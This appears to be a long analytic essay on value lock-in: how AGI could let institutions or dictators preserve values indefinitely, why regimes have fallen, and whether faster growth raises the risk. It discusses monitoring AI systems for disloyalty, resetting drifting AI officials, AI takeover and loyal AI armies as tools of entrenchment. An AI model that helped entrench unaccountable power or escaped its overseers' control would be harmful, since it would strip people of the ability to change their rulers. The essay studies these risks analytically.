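A ruler can also entrench himself without locking anything in. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god but Aten, tried to erase other gods' names and built monuments with names meaning that they would last forever. After his death the old religion gradually returned, and many of the monuments were demolished.

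Stagnation, in which technology or the economy stops advancing, is also different from lock-in. A society without new technology can still change its rulers or religion, and one with locked-in values could keep growing for a very long time. A regime might still choose stagnation to avoid unsettling discoveries.

### Hard cases

Ord's definition doesn't make clear whether a regime is locked in when a world dictator could hold elections but never will, because he can change the regime but his subjects cannot. Under the probability definition, the regime is locked in once a well-informed observer would be almost certain that he will keep it. The observer might not be that certain at first, since the dictator could give up power or reconsider his values. MacAskill still counts the seizure of power as persistently path-dependent. A dictator may well want to entrench himself, and he never has to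 listen to anyone who disagrees with him.

Ord's definition and Finnveden and colleagues' definition disagree about a society that has debated its values for centuries and is open to new arguments but unlikely to change its mind. Ord's would not count this as lock-in, because people could still change course. Finnveden and colleagues' would, and they admit it has the drawback of not distinguishing this society from one that rashly fixed its first guess. However, if every civilisation that reflected for long enough reached the same values, no event would have locked them in, because a well-informed observer would have expected the result all along.

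Human extinction is lock-in under both definitions, but MacAskill thinks it would determine less about the future than people assume. If most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation. If no species did, he gives about even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe. On those figures, the chance that no civilisation would replace humanity here is about one in four. If the replacements were on average as good as humanity, preventing extinction would be worth about 75% less than if nobody replaced humanity. Preventing it would still matter a great deal to the people who would otherwise die.

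The rivalry between the United States and China is the hardest case for Ord's definition. If one of them became dominant after the invention of superintelligence, its system of government might later change beyond recognition, so every part of it could still be changeable. But if the range of likely futures depended heavily on which country had won, the victory would be a lock-in event under the probability definition. This case is also one of MacAskill's main reasons for talking about path dependence.

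### Storing values without error

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI would make it feasible to lock in a wide variety of values, but it doesn't argue that anyone will do so. The argument assumes AI about as capable as people rather than superintelligence. It has three steps.

The first is to store values without losing anything. Writing preserves too little for this. The Bible doesn't contain enough detail to work out what its writers would think of a new technology, and nobody can ask them. An institution could instead store a whole mind, either a digital copy of a person's brain or an AI that had spent years discussing with the institution's founders what they meant by phrases such as "preserving democracy".

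Computers can then protect the stored mind by keeping several copies of each digit and restoring any that differ from the majority. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being corrupted in a year, which is far worse than real hardware. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong after a year is about 0.03%. With 31 copies, ten trillion digits checked and repaired every year for a million years would have only about a one in 40,000 chance of any uncorrected error. More efficient error-correcting codes need much less storage.

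Computation can be protected in a similar way by running each part on several machines and using the most common answer. Keeping the error rate constant raises the number of operations only from w to about w × log w, according to research that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann in 1952.

These methods assume that errors are independent, but an earthquake could destroy all the copies in one building. If the copies are stored around the world, only a global disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

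### Keeping the institution faithful

Storing an institution's values perfectly is useless if the AI systems that run the institution stop following them. The institution therefore has to align those systems and keep them aligned as they learn.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in needs only a relatively easy kind of alignment. The AI need not be smarter than people. It can be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban competitors. Its values need not match its makers' exactly, since founders might prefer a single imperfect transfer of power to machines over handing power to generations of imperfect successors.

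Keeping the systems aligned is harder, because an AI that learns about the world has to change, and its values might change along with its beliefs. Suppose a constitution guarantees democracy, and ten thousand years later someone must decide whether a thousand copies of one digital mind get a thousand votes. The AI officials' values may have drifted by then, so the institution could load the original AI judge from storage, tell it only what it needs to know and ask for a ruling. It could also load many copies, present the evidence to each in a different order and let them debate. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton.

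The institution could frequently reset the AI systems it used for everyday work to a state it had already tested. Other systems that had learned less would supervise them, put them through simulated crises and inspect their internal computations for signs of disloyalty. If AI systems have feelings or interests, treating them like this could be a serious wrong, but an unscrupulous regime might do it anyway.

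### Preventing disruption

The last step is to stop anyone or anything else from destroying the institution. Finnveden and colleagues assume it already has uncontested military and economic power and wants to keep it.

Natural disasters would be a small threat. Ord has estimated a one in 10,000 chance per century that they destroy humanity or permanently end civilisation. If that risk stayed constant, humanity would have only about a 37% chance of surviving a million years. An AI civilisation would be much hardier, because asteroids and volcanoes threaten people everywhere mainly by filling the sky with dust and killing crops, and machines could run on nuclear power until the sky cleared.

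Human opponents would be harder to stop, but the institution could in principle assign an AI to watch each of them. In 2022, renting computing power that probably matched a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times world output. If the price fell a hundredfold, the total would be $7 trillion a year. Finnveden and colleagues expect that far less surveillance would be enough, because the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a rival power or escaping into unclaimed space.

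They think the second step, keeping AI institutions faithful, is the weakest. They know of no credible specific objection to total stability, but they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a regime that accepted complete stagnation could avoid most new situations. Lasting a trillion years would require space travel and some luck with physics. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could be made that stable, and that the arguments fairly robustly support at least a 20% probability that this is feasible. That figure is a judgment rather than a calculation, and it is not the chance that such a society will ever exist.

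### Why regimes have fallen

Rulers have often wanted their regimes to last forever, but foreign enemies ended some of them. The Nazis' "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and the Aztec empire about a century. Foreigners can also unsettle a regime without invading it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet officials lost faith in communism partly because they saw that people elsewhere were richer and happier. Japan had almost given up guns, but that changed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would have no foreign rivals, and countries might also stop threatening one another if defence became much easier than attack.

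Other regimes changed because their leaders died. Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. According to 80,000 Hours, a podcast on global problems, he put the chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia at 80% if he had never aged. Anders Sandberg, a researcher then at Oxford, disagreed. He modelled how age affects political leaders' risk of losing power, and found that without ageing the average dictator would rule for only about four years longer than the current average of roughly twelve. The ambitious people around dictators usually remove them before they grow too old to hold on to power.

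Sandberg's estimate is reassuring if life extension is the only change. But it is an average, and a single dictator who lasted a thousand years would matter more than many who lasted sixteen. It also holds only if dictators still depend on other people. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who replaces the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The copies would not need to wait for him to die, and the main cause of dictators' downfall in Sandberg's data would disappear.

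New technology has changed societies too. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and printing helped spread Protestantism. This source of change would end at technological maturity, when every major technology that could shift power has been invented. It might weaken earlier if one group were so far ahead that no invention could help its rivals catch up.

Finally, people have overthrown their own regimes, usually because soldiers or officials helped or stood aside. A regime that had replaced both with loyal AI would no longer face that danger.

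### How long institutions have lasted

The historical record gives little reason to expect institutions to last. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* puts the average lifespan of constitutions worldwide since 1789 at 17 years, and *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, finds that only half last longer than 19 years. The legal scholar Jones finds that they last longer on average in Western Europe and North America. The political scientist Barbara Geddes compared autocratic regimes that ruled after 1946.

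| Institution | Average lifespan |
|---|---|
| Written constitutions, worldwide | 17 years |
| Written constitutions, Western Europe and North America | 43 years |
| Military regimes | About 9 years |
| Regimes built around one person | About 15 years |
| Single-party regimes | About 23 years |

If half of all constitutions end within 19 years, a constitution's risk of ending is about 3.6% a year. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the risk would have to be about 50,000 times lower. Somewhat better institutions would not reduce it that much, so lock-in on that scale requires AI to almost eliminate the old causes of collapse.

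The longest-lived institutions often survive by changing. According to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014), only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had reached the age of 100. Tom Ginsburg and James Melton said Norway's had survived for 200 years because it was easy to amend. A constitution that lasts for this reason locks in its procedures more than its contents.

States last longer than constitutions, but a state's age is even weaker evidence that its values have lasted. In one version of its data on the lifespans of states, the Cambridge research centre CSER counts a state as ended only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years, so a state could replace its ruling family, laws and religion and still count as the same state.

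*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off, which allowed some to last for millennia. The study covered 324 states over five thousand years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist at the university, says that droughts and other disasters are often only triggers, and that their effect depends on a society's internal condition. If so, an institution protected from outside shocks might still decay from within.

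### Values drift and institutions decay

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias) that immortality does not make values stable. Companies, cities and nations can live indefinitely, but their values change greatly. Software doesn't age either, yet programmers keep changing it and it gradually stops working well. In *Will World Government Rot?* (Overcoming Bias), he suggests that a world government might decay in the same way. Each change to a large program or a legal code tends to make its parts more dependent on each other, so the next change is harder. Older companies grow more slowly, and industries with very few firms innovate less.

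Finnveden and colleagues' argument relies on more than AI systems being immortal. An institution could also restore unchanged copies of its original AI systems to check on every later one, whereas no company has been able to bring back its founders to check on every manager. A stored program stays exactly as it was, and becomes useless only because the world around it changes. The institution therefore has to choose between systems it can trust because they have learned nothing since they were stored, and systems that have learned enough to govern but may have drifted from their original goals. Supervising and resetting the newer systems makes this choice easier but doesn't remove it.

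Decay might also make a regime incompetent without bringing it down. In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that a world government with no outside threats could more easily preserve itself "even if harmful". He also expects such a government to overreach and promise more than it can deliver. If it decayed, its citizens could not leave for another state the way customers leave a decaying company for a competitor.

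### Rules need interpreting

Even an AI whose only goal was to obey its constitution would have to apply it to things the founders never imagined. Suppose the well-informed judges decide that a thousand copies of a mind should share one vote, and the original judge objects when it hears a summary of their reasons. The original judge may have noticed a betrayal of the founders' values, or it may know too little to see that the others are right.

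Finnveden and colleagues suggest treating it as a warning sign if copies of an AI system reach different conclusions after hearing the same arguments in a different order. If the doubt remained, a cautious institution could choose a safe answer that was not the best, then stop its systems from reconsidering the question. At the extreme, it could forbid philosophy altogether, and even an incoherent set of values could survive because nobody was allowed to examine it.

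This reply works, but it narrows the claim. If careful thought eventually leads everyone to similar values, an institution could keep different values only by avoiding such thought. Such an institution might last for a very long time, but it would have to suppress some kinds of inquiry.

### Competition erodes fixed goals

Hanson's other main objection is that rivals with different values will compete, and the values that help their holders multiply will spread. In *On Evolved Values* (Overcoming Bias), he predicts that with enough further evolution, people's descendants will simply value having more descendants. A society that spent its resources on honouring an old constitution would lose ground to one that spent everything on growth.

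Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, agrees that competition between societies is the source of change that technology is least likely to remove. He suggests that this competition might still end if the first country with very advanced AI gained the equivalent of a centuries-long lead, if the great powers divided up the galaxy and bound themselves to respect the borders, or if settlements in space turned out to be much easier to defend than to attack.

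Fixed goals might also be less of a disadvantage in a competition between AI systems than they are now. An AI with the goal of preserving a religion could design factories as well as one whose only goal was growth, and could delay building temples until it was safe to do so. Its only disadvantage would be the resources it eventually used for the temples. But in a close race lasting millions of years, even a small disadvantage could decide the outcome.

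Competition may not keep the future open either. Karnofsky points out that if competition always favoured the most aggressive and hardest-working beings, the long-run result would be fairly predictable, even though nobody had chosen it. He contrasts this with a world that deliberately protects enough diversity to stay unpredictable. Hanson himself thinks competition may make values converge in the long run, but he expects them to converge much faster if central powers regulate competition. He therefore worries that the institutions MacAskill wants, which would be strong enough to limit competition, could cause the lock-in MacAskill fears.

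Hanson also expects any power that dominated the Earth to meet alien rivals in about a billion years, so nothing would be locked in forever. Finnveden and colleagues accept that aliens are the most likely thing to upset an otherwise stable regime. But a regime that lasted a billion years would easily count as lock-in under their definition, which includes value lock-in that lasts only millions of years.

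### Alignment may fail

Lock-in by human institutions requires reliable AI alignment, which nobody yet knows how to achieve. Finnveden and colleagues reply that failure would probably leave AI systems with other goals in control, rather than return society to ordinary politics with its regular changes of government. People could also agree not to build AI they could not control.

Alignment might also partly succeed, with AI systems loyal enough for a government to trust them for decades but drifting noticeably over centuries. Such a world could suffer a very long dictatorship without permanent lock-in. How likely this is depends on how quickly AI systems would drift, and uncertainty about that is also why the second step of the argument is weak.

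### Do the effects wash out?

Many people who care about the very long run think the effects of almost any action fade with time. On this view, preventing extinction has lasting effects because extinct species do not come back, but trying to improve a surviving civilisation is hopeless.

MacAskill replies that constant change in the past does not mean it will continue. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. People have been unable to control the distant future because they die, cannot choose their successors' values and cannot build institutions that stay loyal to them. Technology could remove all three limits. The roulette comparison illustrates his conclusion but does not support it, because friction slows the ball, and the dispute is about whether anything similar will slow down history.

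His argument from consistency is stronger. Many of the same people want to prevent an AI takeover, but AI systems that replaced humanity would probably build a civilisation of their own. Anyone who thinks this would be worse in the long run is already comparing two surviving civilisations, and can't easily insist that nobody can make a similar comparison between a future under American leadership and one under Chinese leadership.

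An event can have lasting effects, however, without meeting MacAskill's condition that it predictably change how good the future is. Suppose people stop ageing and this century's leaders stay in power for a million years. Their values would last, but they might become wiser with experience or more detached from everyone else, so we might not know whether the lasting effect would be good or bad. The washing-out objection is therefore weaker against preventing a sadistic dictatorship than against subtler attempts to improve the future.

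### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime could achieve lock-in without being perfectly stable from the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can expect to stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20, then use the 20 to secure 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with the idea that people might live long enough for medicine to keep extending their lives faster than they age.

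Seventeen such periods would add up to about 1.3 million years. If the regime had a 95% chance of surviving each one, it would have about a 42% chance of surviving them all, and its chance of lasting forever would be zero. If the risk of failure instead began at 5% and halved with each period, the regime would have about a 90% chance of lasting forever. A regime's long-term survival therefore depends on whether it can keep reducing its risks as fast as it extends its plans.

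The historical evidence is mixed on whether regimes become more secure the longer they last. In Sandberg's data, dictators are in the most danger soon after taking power and become safer as they remove their rivals, which is how escape velocity would begin. Their risk later rises again, partly because they age. The premodern states that Scheffer and colleagues studied became more fragile during their first two centuries.

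A group might also choose the values gradually, first securing only its own position and fixing particular laws later. MacAskill thinks the point of no return could therefore come before the technology for permanent lock-in exists. He suggests that the founders of the United States may already have passed that point, if their country wins the race to superintelligence and builds liberal ideas into institutions that AI enforces. The founders intended their values to last, but they could not have foreseen that this was how it would happen.

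Karnofsky adds that a society has to keep avoiding lock-in, because choosing it once may be enough to make it permanent. If the chance of entering a permanent state were 0.1% a year, a society would have a 63% chance of entering one within a thousand years and would almost certainly do so within ten thousand. It could avoid this outcome by making lock-in permanently unlikely, but Finnveden and colleagues observe that it would then already have stabilised something about itself.

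MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the long-run future will be either good or bad, with even odds. An event this century that was equally likely to raise the chance of a good future to 79% or lower it to 21% would reduce the variance by about a third. Such an event would matter enormously, but the less likely outcome would still have a 21% chance of happening.

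He expects most of the reduction to come from causes other than extinction or an AI takeover, such as the concentration of power among people or the division of space. He gives no calculation for the figure, which depends on his view that AGI will probably arrive this century and bring explosive technological progress. Someone who expects slower progress, or who thinks the values of AI institutions would drift, should expect a smaller reduction.

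## Whether faster growth makes lock-in more likely

Even if lock-in is possible, faster growth might not make it more likely. To isolate the effect of speed, suppose that society will invent the same technologies whether growth is fast or slow. Would inventing them in ten years rather than a hundred make society more likely to end up permanently under one government or one set of values?

Several writers think faster growth makes lock-in more likely. Their reasons differ, but together they form an argument with five premises. Most of the premises don't depend on each other, but the argument does depend on the premise that technologies of permanent control will arrive. Without those technologies, the other premises would lead at worst to an ordinary dictatorship, and ordinary dictatorships have always ended.

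### 1. Fast growth widens leads

When output doubles every few months, a country that reaches this pace slightly before its rivals can end up with a far larger economy. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to leave one country or alliance much more powerful than all the others. He thinks it would then probably try to protect its position, and that no foreign rival would be strong enough to stop it.

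But a lead that comes from fast growth shrinks when growth slows. A seven-month lead makes a country's economy 128 times as large as its rival's when output doubles every month, but only 2% larger once growth has fallen back to 3% a year. To keep its advantage, the leader has to do something irreversible before growth slows, such as disarming its rivals. It may choose not to, as the United States chose not to when it alone had nuclear weapons.

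### 2. Rivals, courts and voters have less time to respond

Most checks on power are reactive, so they need time. Poland's Law and Justice party governed for eight years before voters ended its majority. If technology had advanced ten times as fast, the party's first ten months in office would have brought as many inventions as those eight years did. The party could have used them for surveillance or propaganda well before the next election.

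However, people who want to seize power also work at human speed. They have to win elections, replace judges and convince nervous officials that they will succeed, and faster invention does not speed up any of this. Both the president's lawyers and the opposition's would also have advice from AI.

This objection is weaker if the state already depends on machines that obey the president. He can then act without first persuading people to carry out his orders, while a court that might stop him still has to hear both sides before it rules.

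### 3. The technologies of permanent control arrive within a few years

AI that can preserve and enforce a constitution, cheap surveillance, loyal robot armies and treatments for ageing could all arrive in the same short period. MacAskill adds that most new minds would probably be artificial and that their makers would choose what those minds want. A dictator might not need secret police if his subjects had been designed to approve of him. MacAskill also suggests that people might learn to edit their own minds, which could let a zealot make his faith immune to evidence or a party member prove his loyalty by making it irrevocable.

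The best objection is that these dangers come from the technologies, whenever they arrive. Even if a society took a century to invent them, every later ruler could use them. Finnveden and colleagues also caution that AI stable enough to run a lasting institution might take more time to develop after AGI.

A slower society would have one advantage, which is more time to respond. If mass surveillance arrived forty years before robot armies, people could see how governments abused surveillance and pass laws about robot armies before they arrived. The previous premise already covers this advantage. Lock-in requires these technologies, but their arrival adds little to the case against speed.

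### 4. People who live through turmoil will pay for stability

Finnveden and colleagues argue that fast growth would give people a selfish reason to want stability. If AI does much of society's thinking, wars and shifts of power could happen at machine speed. They cite Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which a typical digital mind experiences a thousand years while ordinary people live through one. Someone who only wanted to stay safe and keep their position for a normal lifetime might have to make society far more stable than it is now.

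Much of the cost would come at the start, in setting up central enforcement of treaties and ways to inspect important AI systems. Extending the arrangement from a century to ten thousand years might then cost little more, and a very rich society could easily afford it. MacAskill adds that people who have secured power for a short time seldom see a reason not to extend it. Democrats and fascists, for example, might each think it reckless to leave the other side any chance of returning to power.

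Political leaders have sought stability after turmoil before. In 1815, after a generation of revolution and war, Europe's monarchs set up a system for suppressing revolts. In 1949 the founders of West Germany wrote a constitution that bars amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity.

People who all want stability may disagree about what to stabilise. The monarchs quarrelled over when to intervene, and revolutions spread across Europe in 1848. Finnveden and colleagues consider agreement a larger obstacle than cost, although they think AI that reliably enforced a compromise could make agreement easier. The West German case also shows that people may respond to turmoil by protecting their ability to change governments. Fear of chaos makes a lasting settlement more likely, but that settlement could keep politics open.

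### 5. Cheap weapons create a demand for lasting surveillance

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

His main example is an alternative history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million would destroy a city whatever the punishment, a world of eight billion would have 8,000 such people. Governments could not deter them, and could hardly confiscate materials as common as glass.

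Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary widely. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

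If it is true, protection against every such weapon would require policing that stops crimes before they happen, and some dangers would also require strong global government. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a collar fitted with cameras and microphones, with AI watching the recordings and alerting officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. Because a dangerous discovery cannot be undone, the surveillance would have no obvious end date unless someone invented a defence.

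Faster invention would make the problem more urgent. A laboratory might publish a result and a blogger might explain a week later how to kill millions with it, leaving no time to build a surveillance system from scratch. Governments would therefore have a reason to build one in advance, even if they left it mostly switched off. Bostrom concedes that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", and that political progress might end if a pernicious ideology took over a world government.

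In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way. He had never seen a data series showing that small groups can do more damage than they used to. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who looked for such a trend in 2018 and found no strong one, partly because the heaviest weapons need large support teams. That is good evidence about the past, but AI could give one person the expertise of a team, which would remove the obstacle Sandberg identified.

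Even then, governments might not need to watch everybody. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own the machines, and that laboratories could check the backgrounds of staff who handle dangerous organisms. He also suggests designing surveillance so that several independent parties must consent before anyone can use it. Narrow measures like these would not stop every possible weapon, but they would be much harder to use for permanent control than surveillance of everyone.

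### The case that growth keeps society open

Growth has often weakened the people in power. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) describes how rulers in nineteenth-century Austria and Russia obstructed railways and factories because they feared the new classes that industry would create. In Britain, landowners let industry grow, and in 1846 Parliament repealed the grain tariffs that had kept landowners' rents high.

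Stagnation can also help rulers stay in power. The Tokugawa shoguns governed Japan from 1603 to 1868, restricted foreign trade and forbade most of their subjects to leave. Their rule ended fifteen years after American warships arrived with better weapons. North Korea is far poorer than South Korea, and the same family has ruled it since 1948. If the whole world's economy stopped growing, there would be no richer outsiders to challenge its rulers.

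This is a strong argument against stopping growth but a much weaker one against slowing it, because the evidence from stagnant countries is little help in judging whether growth at Finnveden's proposed ceiling would be safer than growth twice as fast.

Growth unseats incumbents only if other people earn the new wealth. The manufacturers who challenged British landowners were mostly not landowners themselves. An AI boom could instead enrich the companies and governments that already own the chips. Unlike the Austrian emperor, who obstructed railways, a ruler who expected this would have no reason to obstruct AI, because faster growth would strengthen him.

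The economist Benjamin Friedman makes a broader case for growth in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005). He argues that people judge their lives partly against their own past and partly against their neighbours. When most people live better than they used to, they worry less about who is ahead of them and become more willing to accept immigrants, help the poor and support democracy. When living standards stagnate, they become more defensive. Friedman draws his evidence mainly from the histories of the United States, Britain, France and Germany. He acknowledges that the Great Depression is an important exception, because Americans responded to it with the generous reforms of the New Deal.

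Friedman's argument depends on most people's incomes rising. If output grew by 30% a year while most workers lost their jobs and got nothing in return, average income would soar, but the typical person would feel poorer. By his reasoning, politics would then become less tolerant.

### Does income make countries democratic?

In any given year, richer countries tend to be more democratic. That does not prove that getting richer makes a country democratic, because something in its history could have made it both rich and democratic. Suppose one country's income doubles from 20 to 40 while its democracy score stays at 9 out of 10, and another's doubles from 2 to 4 while its score stays at 3. The richer country is always more democratic, even though neither country's score changed as its income grew.

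In *Income and Democracy* (2008), Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, Robinson and Pierre Yared tested whether countries become more democratic as they get richer. They used country fixed effects, a statistical method that compares each country with its own past by removing permanent differences between countries. With this method, they found no link between income and democracy from 1960 to 2000. Over the previous five centuries, richer countries did become more democratic, but differences in their early history largely accounted for this.

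Later studies found evidence for part of the link between income and democracy. Carles Boix (2011) used data going back to the nineteenth century and found that income promotes democracy, but that the effect is smaller in countries that are already rich and depends on which great powers dominate the world. Matteo Cervellati and colleagues (2014) found a positive effect in countries that had never been colonies and a negative one in former colonies, which together averaged to zero. Daniel Treisman (2015) found an effect over ten to twenty years but not over shorter periods. He argues that growth helps a dictator stay in power, but that a richer country is more likely to become democratic when the dictator leaves.

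These replies make it plausible that growth slowly benefits democracy. Przeworski and Limongi also found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, which suggests that wealth protects democracies that already exist.

This evidence offers little reassurance about explosive growth. A decade of such growth could pass before Treisman's effect appeared. The effect depends on dictators leaving power, which might not happen if medicine extends their lives and machines obey them. All the data also come from economies in which rulers needed educated workers.

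### Risk per year and risk per technology

Growth could also prevent disasters by getting society through a dangerous period sooner. Whether it does depends on whether the danger is a state risk or a step risk, a distinction that Bostrom drew in *Superintelligence* (2014) and that the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* summarises. A state risk comes from remaining in a situation, so it increases with time. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from making a change, such as building the first superintelligence, and need not depend on how long the change takes.

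*AI acceleration*, a newsletter article in favour of faster progress, argues that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years rather than twenty reduces exposure to risk. This is true of risk that accrues each year, but if the danger lies in the steps themselves, going faster doesn't reduce it, because society still takes all ten.

Suppose 100 new technologies each carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, and the world also faces a 0.2% annual risk from existing dangers such as nuclear war. The table shows what happens if the world invents the technologies over a century, over a decade, or over a decade but so hastily that the risk from each one triples.

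| Pace | Risk by the time the last technology arrives | Risk over the full century if the yearly danger never falls |
|---|---|---|
| A century | 26% | 26% |
| A decade | 11% | 26% |
| A decade, with haste tripling the risk per technology | 27% | 39% |

In the first column, faster growth brings a large benefit, but the benefit disappears if haste makes each technology about 2.8 times as dangerous. In the second column, there is no benefit even if haste adds no danger, because the fast world still has to get through ninety more years. Faster growth makes the long run safer only if the new technologies reduce the yearly danger.

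Stopping altogether would give an 18% risk over the century, the lowest in that column. But the same 0.2% annual risk would accumulate to 86% over a thousand years.

An intermediate speed may be safest. If the risk per technology rises smoothly with speed, and triples at ten times the present pace, the total risk from inventing all 100 technologies is lowest, at 21%, at about 2.6 times the present pace. At Finnveden's ceiling of five times, it would be 23%. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates how someone could want technology to advance faster than it does now and still oppose explosive growth.

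According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, he thought the risk from each year of waiting for AI was low compared with the one-time risk from AI itself. On that view, avoiding haste matters more than saving time.

### Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes the most developed argument that faster growth is safer. Philip Trammell is an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner runs an investment fund focused on AI.

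In their simplest model, the yearly risk of catastrophe, δ, depends only on the level of technology. Cumulative risk, X, is the sum of δ over all future time, and the chance that civilisation never suffers a catastrophe is e^(−X). Each level of technology contributes its yearly risk multiplied by the time society spends there, so passing through it twice as fast halves the contribution. Speeding up therefore always reduces X if X is finite. If X is infinite, catastrophe is certain and a temporary speed-up makes no difference.

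In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, permanent stagnation makes catastrophe certain, because even a small yearly risk will eventually cause one if it never goes away. They imagine a disaster that returns the world to the technology of 1924. Life might be safer at first, but people would have to survive the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

The first model gives no reason to expect that technology will ever become safe. The second does, because it lets a planner give up some consumption to reduce risk. If A is the most that society could consume and x is the share it does consume, the yearly risk is proportional to A^α × x^β. Because α is above zero, better technology is more dangerous if the planner does nothing. Because β is larger than α, society could reduce its risk by keeping consumption constant and spending all its extra output on safety.

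At first people are poor and value extra consumption highly, so the planner accepts more risk as technology improves. Once they are richer, another car or holiday adds little to their lives, while staying alive to enjoy what they have is worth more. The planner then spends heavily on safety, and the risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution.

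Long-run survival is possible in the second model only if γ, a measure of how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer, is above 1. Many estimates suggest it is. At γ = 1, a 10% rise in consumption is worth the same to rich and poor, and above 1 it is worth less to the rich. In an illustration with γ = 1.5 and a current risk of 0.1% a year, civilisation has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

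Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider the risk from inventing itself. In their model, the yearly risk rises with the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Without any safety policy, faster progress leaves the risk per technology unchanged if ζ is 1, lowers it if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1. The example in which tenfold speed triples the risk per technology corresponds to a ζ of about 1.5. Even when ζ is above 1, a good policy can sometimes make faster progress lower the risk, because some safety measures protect against many experiments at once. For example, testing sewage for new viruses costs the same however many laboratories are at work.

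The 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the growth rate with the lowest cumulative risk is usually positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, growing faster makes people richer and safer. 2PM's business newsletter *Strategy* (2026) quotes the paper's qualification that the safest rate may be finite if risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments, but then ignores it by telling executives that risk is something to outrun.

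The model's most doubtful assumption is that governments choose safety policies well. It has some support from American emissions of sulphur dioxide, which have fallen by more than 90% since 1970 while the economy has roughly quadrupled. But global carbon dioxide emissions have kept rising, and their harm, like the harm from a global catastrophe, falls mostly on other countries and later generations.

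Spending on AI safety also looks far too low. Charles Jones's *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk* (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of output a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of its scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States alone, that would be almost $300 billion a year. Global spending on AI safety was just over $100 million in 2024, according to the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*. Such totals leave out consumption that regulation prevents, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner note about similar figures, but including it would be unlikely to close a gap of nearly 3,000 times.

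Competition may explain part of the gap. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an early draft, a commenter pointed out that even rich countries buy dangerous weapons because they fear conquest. The model leaves out this fear because it has a single planner with no rivals.

### Does the model apply to entrenched power?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner define an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. This might include a permanent dictatorship that tormented its subjects, but would not include one whose subjects lived comfortably. The risk of lock-in also differs from the risk of extinction in several respects, so their results may not apply to it.

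Nobody gains from extinction, so even a selfish planner will spend money to prevent it, but a ruler may gain enormously from entrenching himself. Finnveden and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Aschenbrenner for the idea that richer societies spend more on safety, and suggest that such societies may spend more on political stability for the same reason. Greater wealth could therefore help a bad ruler stay in power permanently, even though it would make a good planner more cautious.

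Protection against one danger can increase the other. Bostrom's collars would make it less likely that someone releases a deadly virus, but more likely that a government never loses power. The model leaves out this tradeoff, because in it spending more on safety always makes people safer.

The risk of lock-in also gives the world less reason to hurry out of its present situation than the risk of nuclear war does. Nuclear war could happen this year, but today's technology probably does not allow anyone to rule forever. Most of the yearly risk of lock-in would begin only once the tools of permanent control existed. Faster growth would bring that period forward, but would shorten it only if reliable safeguards also arrived sooner.

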